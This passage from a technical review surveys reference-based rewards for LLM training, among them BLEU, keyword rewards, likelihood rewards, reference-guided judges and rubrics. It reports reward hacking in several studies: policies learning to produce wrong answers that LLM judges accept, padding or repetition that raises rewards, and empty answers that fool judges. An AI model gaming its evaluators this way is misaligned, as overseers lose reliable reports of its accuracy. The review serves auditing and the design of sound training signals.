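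This test used answers from chatbots that weren't trained to score well on BLEU. ROUGE also seemed a reasonable measure of ordinary summaries before anyone optimised a model against it, so the training experiments are the more important evidence.

### Training on the 5,000 hardest prompts

The researchers drew 50,000 prompts with reference outputs from Tulu 3, an open collection of training data. People had written 45% of the references and language models the rest. Each base model answered every prompt, and the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained with GRPO on these prompts, once with BLEU as the reward and once with the smaller Skywork reward model. They also applied SFT to the same references. Llama-3.1-8B needed a preliminary round of SFT before it could handle chat prompts. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of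 user questions, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

| Base model | Before training | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many steps as GRPO | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

BLEU trailed the reward model by 1.3 and 2.4 points on the Qwen models and led by 0.6 on Llama. This is a strong result for a metric that can detect so little. GRPO alone doesn't explain it, because random rewards brought no meaningful improvement.

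BLEU does less well against SFT. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt, so one pass over the data involves many more updates than one pass of SFT. When the researchers gave SFT the same 1,250 steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. They caution that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, much of the benefit may come from having good references, whatever the training method.

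The results with BLEU also depended heavily on which prompts were selected. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts and Qwen2.5-7B, training on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, random ones 40.7 and the easiest 33.4, slightly below where the model started. One possible reason is that the model's answers to easy prompts already contain what the reference contains, so the remaining differences in BLEU mostly come from incidental wording, and GRPO then magnifies them. Prompt selection can also affect training with the reward model. Using the prompts it scored lowest barely changed the results for Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama's average fell from 31.6 to 27.8.

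The source of the references also mattered. In the same small experiment, the Tulu 3 references gave 45.3, Claude's 42.4 and Gemini's 34.6, which is no real improvement on the base model. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut the policy's answers off at 512, so the policy may have been trained toward a length it could not reach. Agreement with human choices did not reliably predict which references train well. Across five reference writers the correlation was 0.34, which the paper calls moderately strong, but with five data points it is very weak evidence.

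### Facts and human judges

Chang and colleagues checked factual accuracy with VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with whether the answer contains enough supported claims. On a set of long factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.0 when trained on BLEU and 87.0 when trained on the reward model. On history questions, the scores were 54.2 and 50.5. On a third set, of short questions, the two models were level, but the BLEU-trained model's answers were about half as long, and 64% of their claims were supported, compared with 56% for the other model.

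BLEU can favour facts without checking claims because the reference's claims are mostly true, and its names and numbers are hard to match by luck. It can still miss single errors because, as with the treaty, one wrong date reduces the overlap only slightly. When asked the age of the oldest living person, the models trained by SFT, by the reward model and by BLEU all named Kane Tanaka but gave three different birth dates, none of which VeriScore could support.

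In a small human evaluation, two of the paper's co-authors, who had not seen the models' answers before, compared 120 pairs without knowing which model had written which. The first judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's answer outright in the remaining 47.5%. In the 63 cases where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evaluation makes a collapse like that of the ROUGE-trained summaries very unlikely, but it is too small and noisy to show that the two models are equally good.

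### Keywords in order

BLEU gives "1951" no more weight than "the". The keyword method of Jiang and colleagues, called RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), avoids this by scoring content only on the keywords stored for each key point. Their order counts too:

r_content = (1/M) Σ LCS(K_ref, K_ans) / max(|K_ref|, |K_ans|)

where M is the number of key points and the sum runs over them. K_ref is the list of a key point's keywords as they occur in the reference, in order and with repeats, and K_ans is the same list for the answer. LCS is the length of the longest sequence common to both lists, the idea behind ROUGE-L.

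The style reward adds up the results of three to six Python checks per prompt, each of which returns true or false (1 or 0):

r_style = Σ wₙ · checkₙ(answer)

The weights wₙ add up to 1, and content and style count equally in the final reward.

Suppose the language model stores two key points for the treaty, the place with the keyword "Paris" and the date with the keyword "1951". The paraphrase gets full marks for content. The false answer gets 1 for the place and 0 for the date, which averages to 0.5. If both answers pass the style checks, their rewards are 1 and 0.75, and GRPO reinforces the paraphrase. If the language model instead stores both keywords under one key point, the reference has "Paris, 1951" and the paraphrase has "1951, Paris". The longest sequence they share is one keyword out of two, so the paraphrase gets 0.5. The false answer also has one of the two keywords and gets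 the same score. An answer that says the treaty was never signed in Paris in 1951 would get full marks in both cases.

The divisor in the formula is meant to stop padding. If an answer mentions 1951 twice where the reference mentions it once, its score for that key point falls to one half. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that scored only the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer. With that rule, the average over their five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, worse than with no content reward at all (18.1), because the policy learned to write very long answers that contained more keywords. The whole rule was readable, and a careful reader might have predicted the failure, since the rule never lowers an answer's score for added text.

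The choice of keywords also mattered. Keywords picked at random scored 27.0, and those picked by a standard statistical method for finding distinctive words scored 27.4. Keywords chosen by the language model scored about four points higher than either.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | BLEU | Reward model | RLVRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
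| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 46.3 |

All the trained models in this table used 10,000 prompts. RLVRR scored highest in every row, and it also slightly outperformed SFT on 100,000 prompts, which reached 30.5 on the smallest model. BLEU scored lowest of the trained models in every row and made the Llama model, which had already been through full chat training, slightly worse.

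Overlap rewards are also faster to compute than reward model scores, but they shorten training only slightly because most of the time goes to generating answers. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU can score an answer up to 48 times as fast as the smaller Skywork model. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU or RLVRR and 132 seconds with a reward model. Preparing the references, keywords and checks for 10,000 prompts cost about $21.

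### Why the two papers disagree about BLEU

Both teams trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. One team found that models trained with BLEU as the reward scored a point or two below those trained with a reward model, while the other found a gap of five or six points.

The choice of benchmarks explains little of this disagreement, because the papers also disagree on a benchmark they share, the first version of Arena-Hard, which consists of 500 difficult user questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chang and colleagues report 29.3 with BLEU and 29.8 with the reward model, while Jiang and colleagues report 44.1 and 53.5. Jiang and colleagues also included two benchmarks that test detailed instructions, such as required formats, where BLEU might be expected to struggle, but these don't affect the Arena-Hard scores.

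Data selection is a better candidate for explaining the gap. Jiang and colleagues sampled their prompts at random, whereas *BLEUBERI* selected hard ones. In *BLEUBERI*, training with BLEU scored 4.6 points lower when prompts were chosen at random. That is roughly the size of the gap, although the two averages come from different benchmarks and can't simply be subtracted.

The reward model was also stronger. Chang and colleagues used one that ranked 11th on RewardBench, while Jiang and colleagues used its successor, which ranked first in September 2025. Jiang and colleagues also let their policies write up to 1,024 tokens instead of 512. LLM judges tend to favor longer answers, and training with the reward model kept increasing answer length. Length can't fully explain the gap, however, because BLEU was also eight points behind on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length.

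The references also differ. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all of those in the RLVRR experiments, whereas Tulu 3 mixes human and machine writing of varying quality. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.2 on Arena-Hard after SFT on the GPT-4o-mini references, but at most 31.4 after SFT on the Tulu 3 references. Training with BLEU as the reward also produced higher scores with the better references than it had in *BLEUBERI*, but it benefited less from them than SFT did.

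The papers agree more on this last point than their headlines suggest. SFT beats BLEU on all three models in Jiang and colleagues' table, and on two of three in Chang and colleagues' table when SFT is given the same number of steps. BLEU seems to extract some of the value of good references, and to work best on prompts the model handles badly. Neither paper gives much reason to choose BLEU over SFT on the same references for performance alone.

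*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In its comparison, a Llama model trained with a strong reward model scored about 13 points higher on chat and creative writing than the published BLEUBERI model built on the same base. The two models had different training recipes, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the reward.

### Learned similarity scores

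Another way to credit paraphrases that BLEU misses is to have a neural network compare the texts. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained one called PrefBERT, which is small by current standards at 150 million parameters. It reads a reference and an answer, joined into one text, and predicts how a rater would grade the answer. This prediction is used as the reward. PrefBERT was trained on 19,000 such pairs with grades from 1 to 5, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, so a grade of 4 becomes 0.75.

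The team trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore (an older measure that compares a network's numerical representations of the words) and a reference-free reward model. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. The starting model scored 3.59. Training with ROUGE-L lowered the score to 3.37 and BERTScore lowered it to 3.49, while PrefBERT raised it to 3.98 and the reward model to 3.99. The references may have put the overlap measure at a disadvantage, since many came from casual answers on Reddit, and SFT on them scored even lower, at 2.59.

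Human ratings of the model trained on the reward model differed from GPT-4's. Four of the paper's authors graded answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names, and gave that model an average of 2.55, against 3.36 for the one trained on PrefBERT. At least one published figure must be wrong, because the 3.36 is lower than PrefBERT's grade on each of the three datasets it averages. The answers from the model trained on the reward model averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the other, because its training had rewarded length. GPT-4's ratings had not reflected this padding at all. Both papers on BLEU rely mainly on LLM judges of this kind, which is a reason to treat small gaps in their tables with caution.

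PrefBERT lacks much of overlap scoring's appeal to an auditor because its scores are as hard to trace and repair as a preference model's. The auditor can still read the references, and they constrain PrefBERT's rewards more tightly than those of a preference model that uses no reference. Scoring by a judge model or by the likelihood of the reference has some of the same problems with tracing and repair.

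### Auditing an overlap score

An overseer can read everything used to compute an overlap reward for a single prompt, but no one will read it all for a full training set. BLEUBERI's main run used 5,000 references. RLVRR stores up to three references for each of 10,000 prompts, along with keyword lists and between 30,000 and 60,000 small Python functions. Overseers can still search this material and run the scoring rule on the references. Jiang and colleagues did this and discarded prompts whose own reference scored below 0.7 on both content and style.

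A policy can be hard to predict even when anyone can work out its scores by hand. After training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit left over from the model's earlier training. The model trained on the reward model had a similar habit, with "Sure!" in 71% of its answers. Reading every reference and understanding the BLEU formula would have given an auditor no reason to expect either habit.

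A reader can usually trace an RLVRR score to something meaningful, such as a missing keyword or a failed format check. A BLEU score is just as easy to trace, but the result is often uninformative because a long answer's score adds up hundreds of small matches, many of them on words like "in" and "the".

BLEU and RLVRR differ most in how they can be corrected. An auditor who notices that BLEU undervalues the treaty's date can add references, but the formula has no way to give the date more weight than the rest of the sentence. With RLVRR, the auditor can make the date its own key point. This immediately changes the reward for that prompt, in a way anyone can verify, and leaves the scores for all other prompts unchanged. However, training the policy on that prompt can still change its answers to others.

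## Scoring by a model that has seen the reference

BLEU gave a false copy of the treaty sentence twice the score of a true paraphrase. A language model would rarely make that mistake, so researchers have tried using one to compare answers with references. In one approach, a program computes the score from the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after reasoning about the question. In the other, an LLM judge reads the answer beside the reference and grades it. In both cases, anyone can still read the references, but nobody can carry out the comparison by hand.

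### The probability of the reference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their method VeriFree because it needs no separate program or model to check answers. Given a question x, the policy writes its reasoning, z, and then an answer. The program discards that answer, puts the reference answer y* in its place, and runs the policy once over the combined text to obtain the probability of each reference token. The reward is the product of these probabilities:

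r = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and, after a certain piece of reasoning, the policy would write 8/5 seven times out of ten. Exact match would give this reasoning a reward of 1 seven times and 0 three times, while VeriFree gives it 0.7 every time. The average is the same, so both methods have the same objective when only one string counts as correct, and the researchers proved that VeriFree's updates are never noisier than those from exact match. Both methods undervalue reasoning that leads to "1.6", an equivalent answer. This seems to matter little in practice, since the trained model improved only slightly when the researchers added equivalent answers to a collection of 12,000 mathematics problems.

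VeriFree also trains the policy to write the reference after its own reasoning, with a strength proportional to the reward. Zhou and colleagues explain the weighting with an example in which the reasoning arrives at seven apples but the right answer is six. Two earlier methods trained on the reference at full strength regardless of the reasoning, which could teach a model to write "6" after arguing for 7. The reasoning could then mislead anyone who reads it to understand the answer. VeriFree trains only weakly on the reference in this case, because "6" is improbable after such an argument and the reward is therefore low.

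The team trained on about 61,000 questions from many fields, all with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%. It reached 65.9% when the reward came from a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with references. For two smaller policies, the two rewards led to scores within about half a point of each other.

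### Averaging over the tokens

VeriFree is limited to short answers because it multiplies token probabilities. If the three tokens of a reference have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063. If the first probability rises to 0.05, perhaps because the reasoning happened to use a closer synonym, the product becomes five times as large. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean instead, which rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Replacing the mean with the product in RLPR lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

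RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. If the mean probability is 0.80 without reasoning and 0.85 with it, the reward is 0.05. Under GRPO the subtraction alone changes nothing, since it lowers the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, but the floor at zero stops the algorithm from reinforcing the least harmful of several harmful pieces of reasoning. Leaving out this step lowered scores by between two and three points on the two benchmarks where the team tried it.

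Across seven reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6% after training with RLPR. A published model trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier averaged 52.0%, and Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree averaged 49.4%. They also had people mark sampled answers as right or wrong. RLPR's probability reward ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than the trained verifier did, even when a half-billion-parameter model computed it.

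Averaging gives each token less weight as references get longer. The treaty sentence has eight words, which we can treat as one token each. If one piece of reasoning gives the correct year a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, with the other seven probabilities unchanged, the means differ by only 0.11. This is close to the 0.13 drop in BLEU for the wrong year.

### Long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short and long answers, using Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. All the rewards worked on short mathematics answers. Llama's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 17.1% to 42.7% with an ordinary check of the final answer, and to 43.3–44.2% with the likelihood rewards.

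The long answers included about 50,000 mathematical proofs. Before training, the average token of a reference proof had a log-probability of about −1.29 under the Llama model, or a probability of 0.28. For a 200-token proof, the product of the token probabilities is then around 10⁻¹¹², which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. VeriFree therefore gives good and bad reasoning the same reward. So the researchers also tried the logarithm of the product as a reward. It would be about −258 here, and reasoning that made each token slightly more probable might raise it to −250.

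| Training of the Llama model on proofs | Log-probability per reference token | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
| VeriFree | −1.286 | 470 |
| Mean probability, as in RLPR | −1.116 | 9 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | 9 |
| SFT without reasoning | −1.113 | 5 |

The policy learned nothing under VeriFree, as expected from the arithmetic. The other two rewards raised the probability of the reference proofs only as much as SFT did, and the policy stopped reasoning. The few tokens left in the last column include formatting marks. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that these methods had effectively become SFT.

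They can only partly explain why the reasoning collapsed. In the untrained models, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference, so early training favoured shorter reasoning. The reasoning later grew back on tasks with short answers, but not on those with long ones. Penalising short reasoning stopped it from shrinking but made the results worse. The collapse may not be inevitable, since an earlier team that trained roughly ten times as long overtook SFT on long answers.

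These experiments on proofs measured only how probable the reference became, not whether a reader would prefer the new proofs. Jiang and colleagues scored the generated answers directly, and on open-ended tasks their smallest model did only slightly better with RLPR than with SFT. So far, there is little reason to prefer a likelihood reward to plain SFT on the same references for the kind of answer a chatbot usually gives.

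*GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the reference answer to give finer-grained feedback than a check that returns only right or wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several variants of these rewards. One of them, NOVER, ranks the answers in a group by how well their reasoning predicts the reference, and the ranking avoids the problem of vanishingly small numbers.

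The stored reference also prevents one kind of reward hacking. In an experiment from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), the policy earned a bonus when its own answer was probable under the starting model. Its answers became repetitive, because repetition is easy to predict, and grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, while their average quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. When the program scores a fixed reference, the policy can't gain this way because it doesn't write the text being scored.

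### A judge with the reference beside it

An LLM judge can grade long answers without these numerical problems, and it can give credit to a good answer that is worded differently from the reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that are given an instruction, two answers and a reference, and reply only with the label of the better answer.

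The RefEval instructions describe the reference as effective and factually correct. They tell the judge to check facts against it, especially numbers, to consider how closely each answer matches its success, and to mark down content that goes beyond it. An overseer can read that last rule and object that it would penalize an answer for adding a safety warning the reference lacks.

The team tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets of human preferences. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. The judges agreed with the human choice 79.1% of the time with RefEval and 73.7% with the team's best prompt without a reference. The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points compares RefEval with an older prompt that scored 72.3%. Adding a reference to that older prompt without explaining how to use it raised accuracy to only 74.0%.

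Weak judges gained the most from seeing references. Mistral-7B went from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and one mid-sized Qwen model got slightly worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from supplying GPT-4o's knowledge to models that lack it. Stronger judges, including GPT-4o, did improve on a dataset built to mislead judges when people had edited the references.

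Shi and colleagues then used the judges for training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, at a cost of about $40, and the researchers first trained a model on these references with SFT. The resulting model wrote five answers to each instruction and judged all ten pairs itself, using the reference. The researchers then used DPO to train it to prefer its best answer to its worst. They repeated the DPO stage with other ways of picking the best and worst answers, including scoring by the learned preference model ArmoRM.

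| Scores used in the second stage | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference (RefEval) | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
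| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

RefEval matched the learned preference model on Llama and slightly outperformed it on Qwen, although the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points either way. It also did much better than the overlap measures on AlpacaEval. Most of the improvement over SFT came from having the model judge its own answers, even without a reference. On AlpacaEval, this raised the Llama model's score by 13.6 points, and adding the reference raised it by another 5.6. The reference helped most with coding and mathematics.

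There are two reasons to be cautious about this experiment. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, the Llama model's AlpacaEval score dropped from 73.1 to 44.4, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed. This is hard to explain and suggests that the two benchmarks, both graded by other LLM judges, measure different things. Also, the second stage used DPO, so it did not involve searching for answers that the judge overrates.

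### Correct, missing and wrong references

A judge that sees a reference might still ignore it and grade on general impressions. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ExpRL*, a paper on how to train on mathematics questions that a model never gets right. Graded against an answer key, every attempt at such a question scores 0, which gives GRPO no training signal. In ExpRL, a judge instead compares each attempt with a human-written solution that the policy never sees. The judge follows a fixed rubric to give 1 to 5 points for progress, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge is instructed to verify the attempt rather than solve the question, and to give no credit for steps the attempt leaves out.

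One version of the method scores the attempt after each step and rewards each step by the change in score. If the scores after three steps are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, the second step earns +0.5 and the third −0.25. An overseer can then see where the attempt went wrong, according to the judge's scores.

The researchers tested what the reference contributes by having a judge score a fixed set of attempts whose correctness they knew. They gave the judge the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. Scoring a wrong attempt 4 or 5 counted as an error, as did scoring a right one 3 or less. The table shows the average of these two error rates, in percent, for a judge with 4 billion parameters, where guessing would give 50.

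| What the judge sees | Mathematics | Science, open-ended | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference | 17.8 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| No reference | 39.2 | 25.2 | 8.2 |
| Reference for another problem | 50.4 | 36.7 | 10.0 |

In mathematics and science, the reference clearly influences the score. Without it, even a judge with 14 billion parameters had an error rate of 38.5% in mathematics. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters did little better than guessing, whatever it was shown. For code, the reference hardly mattered, probably because the judge could follow what a program does from the code and the problem statement. The experiment doesn't show how a judge treats a reference with one wrong step, which is a subtler mistake than a solution to an entirely different problem.

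The human-written solutions worked far better when a judge used them to score the model's outputs than when the model was trained on them with SFT. After a first stage of training with each method, all models went through the same second stage, which used an answer key. On problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, the model that started with ExpRL's whole-answer scores reached 49.1%, compared with 42.9% for one that used the answer key in both stages. The model that started with SFT reached 20.1%, below the original model's 40.6%. The chat experiments with BLEU had favoured SFT, but most of those references came from language models. Xiang and colleagues suggest that imitating human solutions, which look very different from a model's own reasoning, can damage its ability to reason.

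Their results on code were weaker. In a later experiment with a larger policy, the judge's scores raised accuracy on code from 36.5% to 41.9%, while running the programs against tests raised it to 55.0%.

### What happens when the judge has no reference

Judging without a reference does more harm during training than these error rates suggest, because a policy can learn which wrong answers a judge accepts. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B, had to answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning. This kept its accuracy near 20%, which left plenty of errors to study. The policy wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself without a reference. DPO then trained it to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. A separate program compared its answers to 1,319 test questions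 with the answer key, and the results were not shown to the judge or used in training. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor.

After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had gone from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge's pass rate depends on three numbers:

pass rate = a · t + (1 − a) · f

Here a is the policy's accuracy, t is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. At the start of training, these were about 0.21, 0.96 and 0.65, which gives 0.72. Training raised f to 0.91 in the run Zhou reports in detail. The wrong answers became shorter and tidier, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

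The formula also implies that the pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 − a, since f can't exceed 1. For a policy with 20% accuracy, the maximum gap is 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.735. When the policy could reason at length and got 84% of its answers right, the gap was 0.086.

Other judges accepted many of the same errors. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A panel of judges from three model families accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree before an answer passed. Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges.

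When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the answer key and changed nothing else, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 0.03. This control shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not the training algorithm. It doesn't show that a judge with a reference would have been equally safe, because Zhou didn't train against one. Exact match leaves no judgement for a policy to exploit, and a judge with a reference falls somewhere between exact match and a judge without one. A second policy, Gemma-3-12B, showed the inflation in three of five runs.

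Other evidence suggests that a reference-free judge can be good enough. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy of 1.7 billion parameters against a judge of about 26 billion, built by their own company, FuturixAI. They had adjusted the judge on about a thousand labelled answers so that a score of 0.8 meant roughly an 80% chance of being correct. The policy's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when it was trained with the answer key, and they saw no reward hacking in 100 steps. The judge was much stronger than the policy, and the policy was already right most of the time, so by Zhou's formula the policy had less room to exploit errors. On problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, estimating an average 28% chance of success when the true rate was 17%, and training with it did slightly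 worse than training with the key.

### Letting the judge answer first

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no stored reference, which is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. Telling it to recompute the answer before deciding didn't help much, and it still accepted 72%. The judge was able to solve these problems, but seeing a finished answer had apparently biased its calculation.

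The remedy also prevented the inflation when used as a reward. In one version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match. It passed none of about 380 wrong answers over three training runs. The policy's accuracy hardly changed, however, so the reward didn't teach the policy much.

In effect, the judge writes its own reference, so the method works only as well as the judge can answer the question. Zhou saw this on programming problems, where writing a solution first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one, with 1.7 billion parameters, slightly worse. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence across 11 judges and 21 tasks. Ordinarily, the share of answers the judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct, and a model's ability to answer a question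 was only weakly related to its ability to judge other answers to it. When a judge used its own answer as a reference, the correlation between the two abilities rose by 0.35 on average.

This is a strong reply to the case for stored references wherever a capable judge can settle the question, as in school arithmetic. It is much weaker for open-ended requests, because the remedy relies on a final answer that a program can match, and two good replies to a request for advice may share hardly a sentence. In tests by Shi and colleagues, letting judges write their own references raised agreement with people by only one point over the same basic prompt without references.

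In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that many judges, including some leading commercial models, sometimes accepted answers with no real content because of superficial patterns, even when given the correct answer. Adding 20,000 examples of empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data brought these false acceptances close to zero. The smaller of the two retrained judges still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers (a kappa of 0.90). The researchers tested patterns that were not among the added examples but were similar to them, so other weaknesses may remain.

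### What an auditor can still check

Proofreading references is useful only if the references affect the scores. Auditors can test this without understanding the judge by scoring the same stored answers with the right reference, with no reference and with one from another prompt, as Xiang and colleagues did. In mathematics, the large differences showed that correcting a bad reference would change the reward. In code, an auditor could read every reference program and learn almost nothing about the scores. A finer test would be to change one fact in a reference, such as the year of the treaty, and see whether the scores change accordingly.

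Auditors can estimate how often a judge is wrong, provided they keep checking. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards, so an error rate measured at the start would soon have been out of date. This is a good reason to hold back some references from training and use them to check the judge. Open-ended answers can't be checked by exact match, but a keyword check like that of Jiang and colleagues might serve as a rough substitute.

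Likelihood rewards are somewhat easier to trace than a judge's verdicts. Yu and colleagues show an example in which the policy put two options in the wrong order, and the probability dropped at the token where the reference named the other option. An auditor can find which word lowered the score, but not why the network gave it a low probability. Reproducing the score also requires a saved copy of the policy from that point in training, because the policy changes with every update and the same reasoning and reference can earn a different reward a hundred steps later.

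A judge whose weights stay fixed doesn't have that problem. Auditors can store its version, its instructions and the reference, and rerun the comparison. If the judge writes its own answer first, they can read that answer afterward, but they can't correct it before training the way they could correct a stored reference. They can also rewrite the instructions, for example by removing RefEval's rule against content beyond the reference. Unlike a change to one RLVRR keyword, this could alter the scores on every prompt, and auditors would have to rerun the judge to see how. Even with perfect references, the judge's own biases would still reach the policy through the scores.

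## Rubrics as written targets

A judge that compares an answer with a reference output has to work out which differences matter, but a rubric specifies much of this in advance.

### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Each criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale.

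One of their medical prompts describes a man of 65 kg with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but it recommends only about 150 at first because rapid overcorrection is risky. A language model turned this answer into seven weighted criteria. Four of them are enough to show the arithmetic:

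- The answer calculates the full requirement correctly (weight 5).
- It recommends about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours (5).
- It explains why only a partial correction comes first (4).
- It fails to mention the risk of overcorrection (−1).

The negative weight lowers the sum of the four weights to 13, so dividing by that sum would score a perfect answer at 14/13. Dividing by 14, the highest achievable score, gives a perfect answer a score of 1.

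| Answer | Points | Score | Score with category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meets the first three criteria and warns of the risk | 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B. Calculates 780 and recommends all of it, with no warning | 4 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| C. Recommends 150, explains and warns, but shows no calculation | 9 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| D. Calculates and recommends 150, with no reason or warning | 9 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

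The last column uses the weights from the experiments, where Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with categories weighted 1.0 (essential), 0.7 (important), 0.3 (optional) and 0.9 (pitfall). They describe the pitfalls as positively phrased, so an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. With these weights, the warning makes up a quarter of the total, and C overtakes D.

The wording of a criterion can matter as much as its weight. In the published example, the pitfall's text begins "Does not mention the risks", which suits a negative weight. A judge that took it literally under the category weights would reward the omission, and D would beat A by 0.81 to 0.75. The paper's science example has the opposite problem, because its pitfall has a weight of −1 but states what the answer "must not" assume. A literal reading would take a point from a correct answer. A capable judge may guess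 the intended meaning from the criterion's title. Two examples don't show how common such errors are, but anyone who reads the criteria can find and fix them.

The researchers also had the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up separate verdicts on each criterion. This variant, called implicit aggregation, performed best overall. However, an auditor can see what the judge was asked to consider but not how each criterion affected the rating.

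### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write rubrics. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, includes about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that human-written rubrics identify the better answer more accurately when they are written for one specific question. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that training with a single generic list for every prompt produced a worse model than training with prompt-specific rubrics.

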